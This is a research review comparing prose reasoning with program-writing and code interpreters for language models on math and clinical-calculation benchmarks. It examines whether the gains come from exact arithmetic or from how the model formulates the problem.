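| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.1 | −3.9 | −2.1 | −16.9 | −12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | −7.1 | +0.8 | −11.4 | −3.3 |

In the largest model, each extra digit lowered the score by 7.1 points with prose and did not lower it with Lean. Each extra operation lowered it by 11.4 points with prose and 3.3 with Lean. These slopes come without confidence intervals, so small differences between them mean little. They also depend on the model's starting score, since a score near zero can't fall much further.

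The smallest model is an exception. It scored much higher with Lean than in prose, but its Lean score fell slightly faster with each added operation. Between two and four operations, the share of its programs that ran dropped only from 98.3% to 96.3%, while accuracy halved. With six operations, 91.5% ran and 19.5% were right. The model increasingly wrote the wrong program as the problems got longer, and an interpreter can't correct that.

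### Do more operations just mean more sums?

The operation slope reflects arithmetic as well as keeping track of steps, because every extra operation is another sum to get wrong. Working in prose, Qwen3-8B solved 69% of the six-digit problems with two operations. If all its failures were arithmetic errors, and each sum had the same chance of being right, that chance would be √0.69, or about 83%. The model would then get four sums right 0.83⁴ of the time, or about 48%. It scored 46% on four-operation problems, so arithmetic alone could explain the decline up to that point.

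With six operations, the same calculation predicts 33%, but the model scored 11%. It may have lost track of the steps, or the later sums may have been harder because a product of two six-digit numbers can have twelve digits, and the next operation has to use all of them.

With Python doing the arithmetic, the same model solved every problem with two or three operations, 95% with four, 93% with five and 87% with six. All of the programs ran, so the failures came from programs that set up the problem incorrectly. Problems with more operations are harder to formulate, but this accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy when the model reasons in prose.

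Results from larger models support the same conclusion. Liu and Ran gave Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash one example and no extra training, with internal thinking turned off. On the full benchmark, the models scored 97.1% and 97.9% when writing Lean, compared with about 71% and 89% when writing prose. The scores below are for problems with six operations.

| Digits | Qwen3.5-27B, prose | Qwen3.5-27B, Lean | DeepSeek, prose | DeepSeek, Lean |
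|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87 | 95 | 97 | 96 |
| 4 | 82 | 98 | 75 | 94 |
| 5 | 31 | 95 | 72 | 99 |
| 6 | 21 | 92 | 76 | 94 |

With three-digit numbers, DeepSeek did as well in prose as in Lean, and Qwen was only 8 points behind, so both models could follow six operations in prose. With six-digit numbers and the same trees, the gap grew to 18 points for DeepSeek and 71 for Qwen. Almost all of the program's advantage on the longest problems therefore comes from the length of the numbers.

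This makes it likely that prose with a good calculator would do nearly as well as Lean on GSM-AB, but Liu and Ran didn't test a calculator. With a calculator, the model would usually have to copy twelve-digit intermediate results, which it never has to do in a program, and it could make mistakes in copying them.

The gain also shrinks on other benchmarks. When Liu and Ran tested their trained 8-billion-parameter models on 300 problems from each of three other sets, Lean beat prose by 4.0 points on SVAMP, tied with it on Math401, and lost by 5.0 points on DeepMind Mathematics. On Math401, 16% of the Lean programs failed to run, as did 11% on DeepMind Mathematics, so errors in the code offset the benefit of exact arithmetic even though both sets contain direct calculations, which ought to suit an interpreter.

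### Many steps with easy sums

Models can also fail on long tasks when every sum is easy. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If `apple` is 42 and `chair` is −17, the total goes to 42 and then to 25. The instructions specify every step, so the model has nothing to plan.

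All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to give each total without writing any reasoning. Models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ, which falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right would reach that point after about 69 steps, and one that gets about 95.5% right would reach it after 15. In practice, accuracy per step falls as the task goes on, partly because models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier ones.

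A program could do the whole task with a short loop. A calculator would make the additions exact, but the model would still have to find each number and carry the total forward. Sinha and colleagues tested neither tool, so their result shows that keeping track is difficult, but not how much of that difficulty each tool would remove. *LEAD* (2026) reports a similar decline on puzzles when the prompt gives the solution strategy and the models have no tools. It also reports that majority voting can't correct a model that consistently gets one step wrong.

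Reasoning before answering also helps. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps in a single turn without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. An interpreter should therefore matter less for reasoning models on tasks like this.

### Tasks with almost no arithmetic

Gao and colleagues tested Codex on five tasks where a calculator would have little or nothing to do.

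| Task | Answer only | Prose | Program | Program's gain over prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored objects in a row | 75.7 | 86.3 | 95.1 | 8.8 |
| Dates | 49.9 | 64.8 | 76.2 | 11.4 |
| Penguins in a table | 71.1 | 79.2 | 93.3 | 14.1 |
| Repeating words | 81.3 | 68.8 | 90.6 | 21.8 |
| Counting objects | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 | 23.7 |

All five gains are larger than the 6.4 points that programs gained on GSM8K. The word-repetition result is the least reliable because it comes from only 32 questions, and the gain is just seven more correct answers. Prose also did worse than direct answering on that task, so part of the gain may come from unhelpful prose examples.

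One question gives a table of penguins, adds one called James, deletes one called Bernard, and asks how many are under 8 years old. When Codex reasoned in prose, it noted that Bernard was gone but still counted him along with Louis, and answered 2. Its program removed Bernard from a list and filtered the rest by age, which gives 1. In the word-repetition task, a typical instruction is to say "duck" four times but also say "quack" halfway through. The program handles this with a loop and a condition, so the model doesn't have to count the words as it writes them.

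The interpreter helps in a different way on date questions. In one, Jane turns 16 on February 28, 2017, and the question asks for the date 24 hours later. Codex wrote in prose that February ends on the 28th, then answered February 29. The program used a Python date library, which has the calendar built in.

As the number of colored objects in a row increased, prose reasoning became erratic and less accurate, while programs stayed close to 100% accuracy. Hard sums can't explain this widening gap, because the numbers remain tiny.

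These gains can't come from arithmetic, except perhaps a little in the counting task, which ends by adding a few small numbers. They could come from structure, because a program lists every object with its color before answering, which might help even if nothing ran the program. The best evidence against this is that text-davinci-003 did much worse at counting objects when it traced its own programs than when it reasoned in prose, but did much better when Python ran them. The gain in counting, at least, seems to depend on running the program.

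Structure still matters in these tasks because the model has to write the correct program. On colored objects and dates, programs without comments or meaningful names did worse than prose, even though Python ran them. The most likely explanation is that these names and comments help Codex choose the right list operations, and the interpreter carries them out reliably.

### Which algebra questions benefit

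AQuA's multiple-choice questions involve another kind of work that a calculator can't do. Programs helped most with those on equations, iteration and similar topics, and made little difference on arithmetic, probability and geometry.

Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that programs help more with harder problems. The pattern also fits the more specific explanation that Python's equation solvers and loops produce most of the gain. If exact arithmetic were the main benefit, the arithmetic questions should have improved too, unless their numbers were small enough for Codex to calculate correctly without Python.

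The breakdown is only a rough guide, because Chen and colleagues sorted 253 questions into eight types, an average of about 32 per type. The program also doesn't always produce the final answer. In one question, two trains set off toward each other, and the program calculates that they meet after 2.05 hours. The model then has to add 2 hours and 3 minutes to 11 a.m. to get the clock time.

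## Do models fail at setting up the problem or at calculating the answer?

A language model that must answer a GSM8K problem immediately fails mostly at calculating, but when it can write out its steps, most of the remaining errors are in setting up the problem. The gain from programs is measured against models that already write their steps in prose, so evidence that prose steps mainly help with calculation doesn't show that exact arithmetic explains the further gain from programs.

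### One question, four tests

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* measures how well models set up a problem and how well they calculate the answer separately, by turning each word problem into four tests. In its example, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes.

| Test | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | Weng earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. How much did she earn? | 10 |
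| Calculation | What is the value of 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |
| Numerical formulation | The same word problem, with an instruction to give only the expression | 12 × (50/60) |
| Symbolic formulation | Weng earns $x an hour and works y minutes. How much did she earn? | x × (y/60) |

The researchers tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K and SVAMP. They told each model either to answer without showing reasoning or to think step by step. GPT-4o-mini wrote the symbolic versions of the GSM8K problems, which the researchers checked by putting the original numbers back in. GPT-4o-mini also graded the symbolic answers and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 120.

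Without written reasoning, the models were much better at setting up GSM8K problems than at calculating the answers. But Llama-3 8B still gave the right symbolic expression for only 45.7% of problems, and Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8%. The next table shows how many percentage points each score rose when the models could reason in prose first.

| Test | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
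|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Calculation | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Numerical formulation | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Symbolic formulation | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Prose reasoning improved calculation by 58.7 points on average but symbolic formulation by only 6.7, and it barely changed formulation in the two largest models. The researchers conclude that it mainly helps models calculate.

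However, "calculation" here includes more than arithmetic. Most GSM8K expressions contain several operations, and prose lets the model write down each intermediate result, so part of the 58.7 points must come from keeping track of those results. The SVAMP scores support this, because SVAMP problems take only one operation and even the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters calculated the answers well without prose. They often did this better than they formulated the problems.

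Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found the same difficulty in an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B. It did well on sums of two numbers, such as 143 + 81, but got at most 12% right when there were three, as in 75 + 16 − 48. In 62% of the three-number problems, at most one of the numbers reached the place inside the model where the answer forms.

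The formulation tests are also harder than they look, because the model has to put the entire solution into one expression. Llama-3 8B did this for 56.7% of the symbolic problems when it reasoned in prose. But its score on the whole problems rose by 64.8 points, so it must have solved at least 64.8% of them. This suggests that it could set up some problems that it couldn't write as a single formula in letters, although the researchers think remembered answers from training may explain some of the gain. In a 2022 test, Codex's score also fell sharply when it had to write each program as one expression. The symbolic scores therefore probably understate how well these models formulate problems when they can work in steps.

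### Prose and programs have different baselines

The 58.7-point gain in calculation is measured against answering immediately, while the gain from programs is measured against reasoning in prose. When Chen and colleagues tested Codex on GSM8K, it scored 43.4 points higher with prose reasoning than with an immediate answer, and another 8.5 points higher with programs. Even if better calculation explained all of the first gain, the second could have a different cause.

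Suppose a model sets up 90 of 100 problems correctly. It calculates 20 of those 90 correctly when it has to answer immediately and 85 when it reasons in prose, so all 65 extra correct answers come from better calculation. Of the 15 problems it still gets wrong in prose, 5 are calculation errors and 10 are formulation errors. If the model then solves 94 problems by writing programs, exact arithmetic can explain at most 5 of the 9 additional correct answers, and better formulation must explain the rest.

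In this example, reasoning in prose eliminates most of the calculation errors, so the interpreter has few left to fix. Recent models also make few calculation errors when the numbers are small. In Shrestha and colleagues' tests, nearly all of GPT-4o's errors on problems with small numbers were reasoning errors.

### Looking inside the model

A model might pass separate tests of formulation and calculation without performing them as separate stages when it solves a whole problem. The study that ran the four tests used activation patching to check this. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers, called activations, that represent the text. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on one problem, saves the activations from one layer, and pastes them into the same layer while the model works on another problem. If the answer changes,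 those activations contained something the answer depends on.

For example, one problem might call for 5 + 3 and another for 11 − 7. The model would normally answer 4 to the second. The researchers pasted activations from the first problem into the second and watched which answers became more likely in Llama-3 8B:

- From layers 13 and 14, the answer 18 became more likely. This is 11 + 7, so the addition had moved across but the numbers had not.
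- From layers 15 and 16, the answer 8 became more likely, because the numbers 5 and 3 had started to move across too.
- From layer 18, the model gave 8 almost every time.

The model therefore settles on the operation around layers 13 and 14, brings in the numbers, and computes the result around layer 18. The researchers call this sequence "abstract-then-compute". Pasting activations from a problem with letters, x − y, into one that called for 5 + 3 also pushed the answer toward 2, so the model had represented subtraction in a form it could apply to the numbers in another problem. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B went through the same stages in later layers.

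This order suits handing the calculation to an interpreter, since the model has chosen the operation before it works out the result. But the test problems had only one or two operations and numbers up to 50, and the models answered without writing any reasoning. Llama-3 8B solved just 16.5% of the two-operation problems, so the researchers left it out of that part of the analysis.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied longer problems based on GSM8K, with and without prose reasoning, and divided the solving process into four stages. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, details such as names have faded by layer 22, and the model has planned the operations by layer 36. The numbers arrive at layer 40, and the calculation finishes at the last layer.

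They used these stages to find out why an irrelevant detail can make a model fail. They paired each problem that the model got wrong because of a distracting clause with a version that it got right, which had a harmless clause of similar length instead. Pasting activations from the harmless version into the model's run on the distracting one almost completely restored the correct answer up to layer 22, but had little effect by layer 36. The distraction must therefore cause the error between those layers, while the model is choosing its operations.

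Qu and Gomes then doubled the output of 134 attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text) that had worked against the distraction. This corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen heads in other layers. Doubling a group of heads that had pushed toward the distraction still corrected 33%, so the two groups' roles aren't simply opposite.

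An interpreter can't correct a wrong choice of operation. Writing a program might still make a model less likely to be distracted, but Qu and Gomes didn't test this.

### Giving the model a plan first

Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken some failures to carry out a plan for failures to make one. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested planning and execution separately. A model wrote a plan, which for math problems was a Python program. The model then stated the answer directly, worked through the plan in prose, or left it to Python. The paper also tested immediate answers and ordinary prose reasoning, both without a plan. The scores are percentages.

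| Benchmark and method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | | | | |
| Immediate answer | 12.5 | 20.1 | 39.1 | 32.8 |
| Prose | 56.2 | 86.4 | 96.1 | 94.2 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 10.6 | 19.6 | 42.2 | 39.3 |
| Plan, then prose | 45.0 | 78.7 | 94.7 | 92.0 |
| Plan, then Python | 59.8 | 80.3 | 94.4 | 90.5 |
| **GSM-Hard** | | | | |
| Immediate answer | 2.9 | 4.4 | 12.8 | 12.3 |
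| Prose | 20.3 | 32.4 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 3.0 | 5.5 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Plan, then prose | 18.7 | 32.4 | 49.7 | 51.5 |
| Plan, then Python | 44.2 | 57.9 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

On GSM8K, a plan alone made little difference when the model had to answer immediately, changing the score by between −1.9 and +6.5 points. Letting the model work through the plan in prose added another 34 to 59 points. This agrees with the four-part test, since the models could often say what to calculate but couldn't do the calculation without writing anything down.

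On GSM-Hard, which has larger numbers than GSM8K, every model scored within 2 points of its ordinary prose score when it worked through a program in prose. Having Python run the program instead added 18 to 26 points. Almost all of the gain from programs therefore came from execution, and most of it was probably from exact arithmetic, since the steps are the same as in GSM8K. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because many of GSM-Hard's official answers are wrong.

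On GSM8K, however, prose beat executed programs for three of the four models. Llama 3.1 8B's programs failed on 19.7% of the problems, and only 1.3% of the programs failed to run. Its prose failed on 13.6%, including failures from bad arithmetic, so the model must have set up more problems wrongly in code than in prose. The prompts may be part of the reason, because Sprague and colleagues used different examples for the programs that Python ran and the programs that the models worked through themselves.

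Sprague and colleagues also tested three sets of logic problems, with a theorem prover in place of Python. Across all five benchmarks, the external tool beat prose in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. It never beat prose on FOLIO, where the model has to translate ordinary sentences into formal logic. Between 17% and 47% of those translations failed to run because the model hadn't written valid input for the prover. They replaced the missing answers with random guesses.

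Sprague and colleagues describe prose reasoning as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such tools. That description fits GSM-Hard well but not GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy enough that most of these models do slightly better with prose than with the exact tool.

### Equations without the words

Chung and Toshniwal (2026) later studied calculation errors in models that do write out their steps. In *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to solve GSM8K problems by writing only equations. For Weng's babysitting problem, the model would write 12/60 = 0.2 and then 0.2 × 50 = 10. They scored the model's own final answer, then had software evaluate the equations instead.

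The software scored 67.6% on GSM8K, and the model scored 67.9%. On *GSM-Symbolic*, whose numbers tend to be somewhat larger, the software scored 65.7% and the model scored 63.7%. The software should have scored much higher than the model if the model often set up the right equations but miscalculated. Chung and Toshniwal conclude that the main problem is wrong equations rather than wrong arithmetic.

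This is consistent with the finding that models fail mostly at calculation when they answer immediately. Here the model writes down each result before using it, which removes most of the difficulty of calculating, but it still sets up about a third of the problems incorrectly.

The two scores could be nearly tied even if the model made a few arithmetic errors, because the software can also miss problems that the model gets right. When Chung and Toshniwal trained the model to use descriptive names instead of numbers, the software's score on GSM8K was 5.9 points below the model's. Either the software couldn't evaluate some of the equations, or the model reached the right answer despite writing a wrong equation. With the numerical equations, similar losses may have offset some of the arithmetic errors that the software fixed.

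Training on equations alone also made the model worse at setting up problems. A version trained on the original prose solutions scored 77.0%, about 9 points higher than the one that wrote numerical equations. The words around the equations seem to help the model choose the right calculation, as comments and meaningful names did in Codex's programs.

### Harder problems

The strongest models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so it is of little use for studying how they formulate problems. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made formulation harder by rewriting competition problems as stories. In one version, they also hid some of the conditions behind small puzzles. For instance, a story might give the number of different pairs that a set of indicator lights can form (300) instead of the number of lights (25).

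On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, GPT-5 scored 90.0% with the original wording, 80.0% when the problems were told as stories and 66.7% when some conditions were hidden. Across the 61 models in the study, most errors came from formulating the problem incorrectly. GPT-5 formulated 81.4% of problems correctly on average, and it answered 82.7% of those correctly.

Models therefore still fail at both stages on problems like these. But solving a competition problem after formulating it can require a proof or a clever way of counting, so not all second-stage errors are arithmetic. An interpreter would help only when the model could turn the rest of the solution into a program.

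### What still goes wrong in programs

Chen and colleagues read the errors that Codex made when it wrote programs for the financial questions in TATQA. They examined 198 numerical questions that it had got wrong:

| Type of error | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values | 47% | 93 |
| Wrong logic | 33% | 65 |
| Both | 15% | 30 |
| Judged correct after all | 5% | 10 |

A wrong value means the program assigned the wrong number to a variable, for example by taking revenue from the wrong year. Wrong logic means the program combined its numbers incorrectly. Counting the answers with both errors, 62% had a wrong value and 48% had wrong logic.

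Python did the arithmetic, so none of these failures is an arithmetic error. More exact calculation would not fix them or the GSM-AB programs that ran but gave wrong answers.

The 198 failures don't establish that formulation was also the main problem in prose. They remained after Python had removed the arithmetic errors, so they can't show how many it removed. The 7.6 points that programs gained over prose on TATQA could have come mostly from exact arithmetic, even though none of the remaining errors were arithmetic.

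The large share of wrong values also reflects the benchmark. On TATQA, the model has to find the right figures among many others in a table, whereas a GSM8K problem includes the few numbers it needs. Chen and colleagues say that wrong values are common in prose too, but they don't give a comparable breakdown of the prose errors. Sorting those errors by type on the same questions would show which kinds the programs removed.

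## How does the answer depend on the model and on what it is given?

Programs help only if the model can write them well, and exact arithmetic helps only where the model would otherwise make calculation errors. On GSM8K, writing programs instead of prose lowered one early OpenAI model's score by 18 points and raised its successor's by 19. When researchers supplied both the formula and the values for medical calculations, having Python do the arithmetic changed accuracy by between −8 and +7 points. Supplying the formula raised accuracy by about 30 points or more. Reasoning models with access to Python often ignore it, and some do worse with it, unless they are trained further to use it.

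### When the model can't write the program

Gao and colleagues tried their method on three successive OpenAI models trained mainly on text. The scores are for GSM8K.

| Model | Prose | Program | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5 | 8.6 | −17.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9 | 65.8 | +18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.3 | 69.8 | +4.5 |

Python was equally exact for all three models, so exact arithmetic can't explain why programs hurt the first and helped the second. The first model wrote too few correct programs, which Gao and colleagues attribute to its weak coding ability. Two early versions of Codex scored lower than the main one, but their relative gain from using programs instead of prose was similar. So skill at writing code seems to matter more here than general ability.

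The program score rose by only 4.0 points from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, while the prose score rose by 18.4, so the advantage of running a program over reasoning in prose shrank by 14.4 points. These scores don't show whether the newer model was better at arithmetic or at setting up problems.

With the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002, a calculator recovered 20% of the gain from Chen and colleagues' programs but only 14% of the gain from Gao and colleagues' programs. The prose score was the same in both comparisons.

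The gain doesn't require solved examples in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3 only an instruction, it scored 57.0% on GSM8K with programs and 40.5% in prose. Its average over five benchmarks was 66.1% with programs and 53.7% in prose. These results make it less likely that better-chosen examples explain the advantage of programs, although the prose scores came from another team's prompt.

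### Smaller gains with GPT-4

Chen and colleagues later repeated some of their tests with GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Codex, prose | Codex, program | Gain | GPT-4, prose | GPT-4, program | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 71.6 | 8.5 | 92.0 | 97.2 | 5.2 |
| SVAMP | 76.4 | 85.2 | 8.8 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 0.4 |
| AQuA | 45.3 | 54.1 | 8.8 | 72.4 | 84.4 | 12.0 |
| FinQA | 40.4 | 64.5 | 24.1 | 58.2 | 74.0 | 15.8 |

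GPT-4's smaller gains on GSM8K and SVAMP are weak evidence about the role of arithmetic, because GPT-4 had only 8 and 3 points left to gain when it reasoned in prose. Programs eliminated a larger share of GPT-4's wrong answers on GSM8K than of Codex's, a net 65% compared with 23%.

FinQA is better evidence that the arithmetic component shrank. Most of Codex's gain there appeared to come from arithmetic, and GPT-4's gain was a third smaller, even though GPT-4 still had plenty of room to improve, getting 41.8% of the questions wrong when it reasoned in prose. On AQuA, where a calculator had added nothing and most of the gain probably came from equation solvers, GPT-4 gained more than Codex.

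We would expect this pattern if GPT-4 made fewer arithmetic errors but still benefited from solvers and loops. The evidence is only suggestive, because Chen and colleagues report no GPT-4 scores for prose with a calculator. The gain on AQuA also grows only slightly, from about 22 additional correct answers with Codex to about 30 with GPT-4.

### Supplying the formula and the values

Clinical calculators are fixed formulas or scoring tables that turn a patient's measurements into a number, so researchers can give the model the expression it would otherwise have to find. The anion gap, for example, is sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate. For a patient with values of 140, 104 and 24, it is 140 − (104 + 24) = 12.

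Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on MedCalc-Bench Verified, a benchmark with 20 patient cases for each of 55 calculators. They varied what the model was given and what did the calculating. The scores are percentages of all 1,100 cases.

| What the model received | What calculated | 7 billion | 32 billion |
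|---|---|---|---|
| Note, cut to 120 words | Model | 19.6 | 28.7 |
| Note, cut to 250 words, and correct values | Model | 29.2 | 49.8 |
| Whole note, correct values and formula | Model | 72.0 | 83.5 |
| Whole note, correct values and formula | Python | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| Whole note | Python | 28.0 | 44.7 |

When the models were given the formula and the values, Python added 3.3 points for the smaller model (95% confidence interval −3.5 to 10.4) and 7.1 for the larger one (0.5 to 14.6). The first gain could be due to chance, but the second probably isn't. The intervals are wide because cases that use the same calculator tend to succeed or fail together, so for this comparison the 1,100 cases carry about as much information as 120 to 190 independent ones.

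The smaller model gained less partly because some of its programs returned no valid answer. It gave a wrong answer in 28.0% of attempts when it calculated by itself and in 18.0% when it wrote programs, but another 6.7% of the programs returned no valid answer, which offset two-thirds of the reduction in wrong answers. Only 0.7% of the larger model's programs failed this way. Adding two lines of advice about syntax and dates raised the smaller model's score to 78.0%, but Ocampo Osorio and colleagues chose those lines using the test cases, so they treat this result as exploratory.

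Two other models had the same formulas, values and interpreter, but writing programs helped one and hurt the other. Phi-3.5-mini rose from 53.0% to 57.1%, while Mistral-7B fell from 39.1% to 31.4% (a gain of 4.2 points and a loss of 7.6 before rounding). A model that can't reliably copy a formula into working code can lose more from writing a program than it gains from exact arithmetic.

This is close to a test of arithmetic offloading, since the model mostly just has to put the supplied values into the supplied formula. But it still has some formulation to do. In the programs that still failed, the models converted units that needed no conversion or chose the band next to the correct one in a scoring table.

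### Where the clinical gain comes from

Four of the 55 formulas produce much of the gain. Current guidelines have replaced these formulas, but the benchmark still gives credit for the old versions. On these four, the smaller model scored 71.0% with programs and 28.3% when it calculated by itself, and the larger model scored 90.0% and 36.5%.

Each calculator has 20 cases, so the four make up 80 of the 1,100. Their contribution to the smaller model's overall gain is

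(71.00 − 28.25) × 80 / 1,100 = 3.1 points

out of 3.3. For the larger model, it is 3.9 out of 7.1. On the other 1,020 cases, Python added only about 0.2 and 3.4 points. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues note that leaving the four formulas out keeps each gain within its original interval, but those intervals are wide enough to hide a large change.

There are two plausible reasons for such a big difference on so few formulas. First, the arithmetic may be hard to do in prose. Newer equations have replaced older ones for kidney function, liver disease and heart risk, for example, and equations of these kinds often contain powers or logarithms. Second, the model may switch to the newer version from memory when it calculates by itself. The first reason would mean that the gain comes from exact arithmetic, which a calculator with the right functions could also provide. The second would mean that it comes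 from writing the formula out as code.

### Withholding the formula

When the larger model had to recall the formula and find the values in the note, its score with programs fell from 90.5% to 44.7%, and the smaller model's fell from 75.3% to 28.0%. Python's arithmetic was still exact, but the programs often used the wrong formula or the wrong values. One program used the patient's heart rate where it needed the breathing rate.

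Ocampo Osorio and colleagues withheld the formula and the values together, so this comparison can't show which mattered more. Their tests with ready-made functions provide a clue. They wrote exact functions for 22 of the calculators, covering 440 cases, and had the system give no answer on the rest. On those 440 cases:

| Method | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made function, correct values supplied | 100.0 | 100.0 |
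| Ready-made function, model finds the values | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Program, formula and values supplied | 84.2 | 98.6 |
| Program, neither supplied | 39.6 | 57.6 |

Having to find the values lowered scores with the functions by only about 3 points, so most of the 40-point losses for programs probably came from not having the formula. Having the formula also makes it clear which values to look for. However, the 22 functions cover only laboratory, physical and date calculations, and finding the right information may be harder for calculators that add up points for symptoms.

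*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026), an audit of the same benchmark, found a similar effect when it added each calculator's specification to the prompt. The score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu AI, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Its successor, GLM-4.7, was tested on a quarter of the cases and rose from 36.0% to 85.5%. Both models could run Python but were not told to. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes did, which would explain why its score without the specifications was higher than GLM-4.7's.

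The audit attributes roughly 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to finding values. The formula estimate is the most reliable because it compares the same model with and without the formulas in its prompt. The arithmetic estimate compares the GLM models with GPT-5.2, a stronger model that also had search and other tools, so it includes errors other than arithmetic ones.

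A tool that does exact arithmetic can still give wrong answers if its code contains mistakes. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, including a misspelling of "liver disease" that gave every patient with the condition zero points for it.

Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, compared ready-made calculators with a code interpreter directly. Their results, as summarized in the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, show that ready-made calculators reduced wrong answers from 88% to 16% for systems based on Llama and from 64% to 4.8% for those based on GPT. A code interpreter alone did less well. Since both tools calculate exactly, the likeliest reason is that a ready-made calculator already contains the formula. (The starting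 error rate depends on the setup. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues cite the same work for an error rate of about one-third when ChatGPT had no tools.)

### Reasoning models with access to Python

Many reasoning models can stop to run code and then continue with the result, which the original program-of-thought method didn't allow. They could in principle gain more from an interpreter, but without special training, some do worse when they can use one.

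*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems.

| Model | No tool | Python available | Average calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3 | 39.5 | 1.38 |

The 30-billion-parameter thinking model lost 8 points while making almost no tool calls, so bad code can't be the reason. Something about the instructions for using the tool must have disrupted its reasoning. A score with Python available may therefore not measure the interpreter's contribution at all.

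Smaller models show the same tendency less clearly. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) reports average scores across five competition benchmarks. Access to Python lowered the average from 32.2% to 29.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 65.0% to 62.6% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but both drops are smaller than the uncertainty of 5 to 6 points in each score. On BeyondAIME itself, Qwen3-4B-Thinking did slightly better with Python, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found.

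### Training changes the comparison

Training can make models use Python much more, but it can also damage the prose reasoning that serves as the baseline. Qwen3-4B-Thinking originally scored 54.3% on BeyondAIME without any tool. After Cheng and colleagues trained it on solutions that used Python, it scored 53.5% with Python and 34.1% without. The training had only made the model dependent on Python, so the 19.4-point gap doesn't measure a gain from the interpreter. Without Python, the trained model still wrote programs, invented their outputs, and often ran out of space before it finished.

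Mixing ordinary prose solutions into the training data raised the score without Python to 49.0% and left the score with Python at 53.0%. The apparent gain from Python shrank from 19.4 points to 4.0, mostly because the prose baseline had recovered. Estimating what an interpreter adds to a trained model therefore requires comparing it with the best prose version of that model, not just with the same model with its tool switched off.

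After reinforcement learning on harder problems, the final models reached 96.7% and 99.2% on the 2025 AIME. Cheng and colleagues report that this stage improved results both with and without the tool, so better reasoning must explain part of the improvement.

Hwang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write one short plan in prose and do everything else in code. It averaged 78.1% across their five benchmarks, compared with 65.0% for the original model working in prose. ASTER-4B, which uses the same base model but alternates between prose and code, averaged 73.8% and made nearly twice as many Python calls.

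The 13-point improvement over the original model can't all be due to the interpreter, because the new model was also trained with reinforcement learning on thousands of math problems. A prose-only version with the same training would show how much of the improvement needs code.

### Calculating, searching and checking

A Python call alone doesn't show whether the model needed exact arithmetic. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) distinguishes between a calculator pattern, where the model reasons in prose and uses code for direct computation or checking, and an algorithmic pattern, where it expresses the whole problem as a program. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes three uses of code: turning an insight into a computation, exploring possibilities and testing guesses, and handing over tedious calculations. Only the last is close to offloading arithmetic,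 and even that can involve more than a calculator could do. *CoRT* (2025), for example, lists factoring numbers, running random simulations and inverting matrices among the uses of code.

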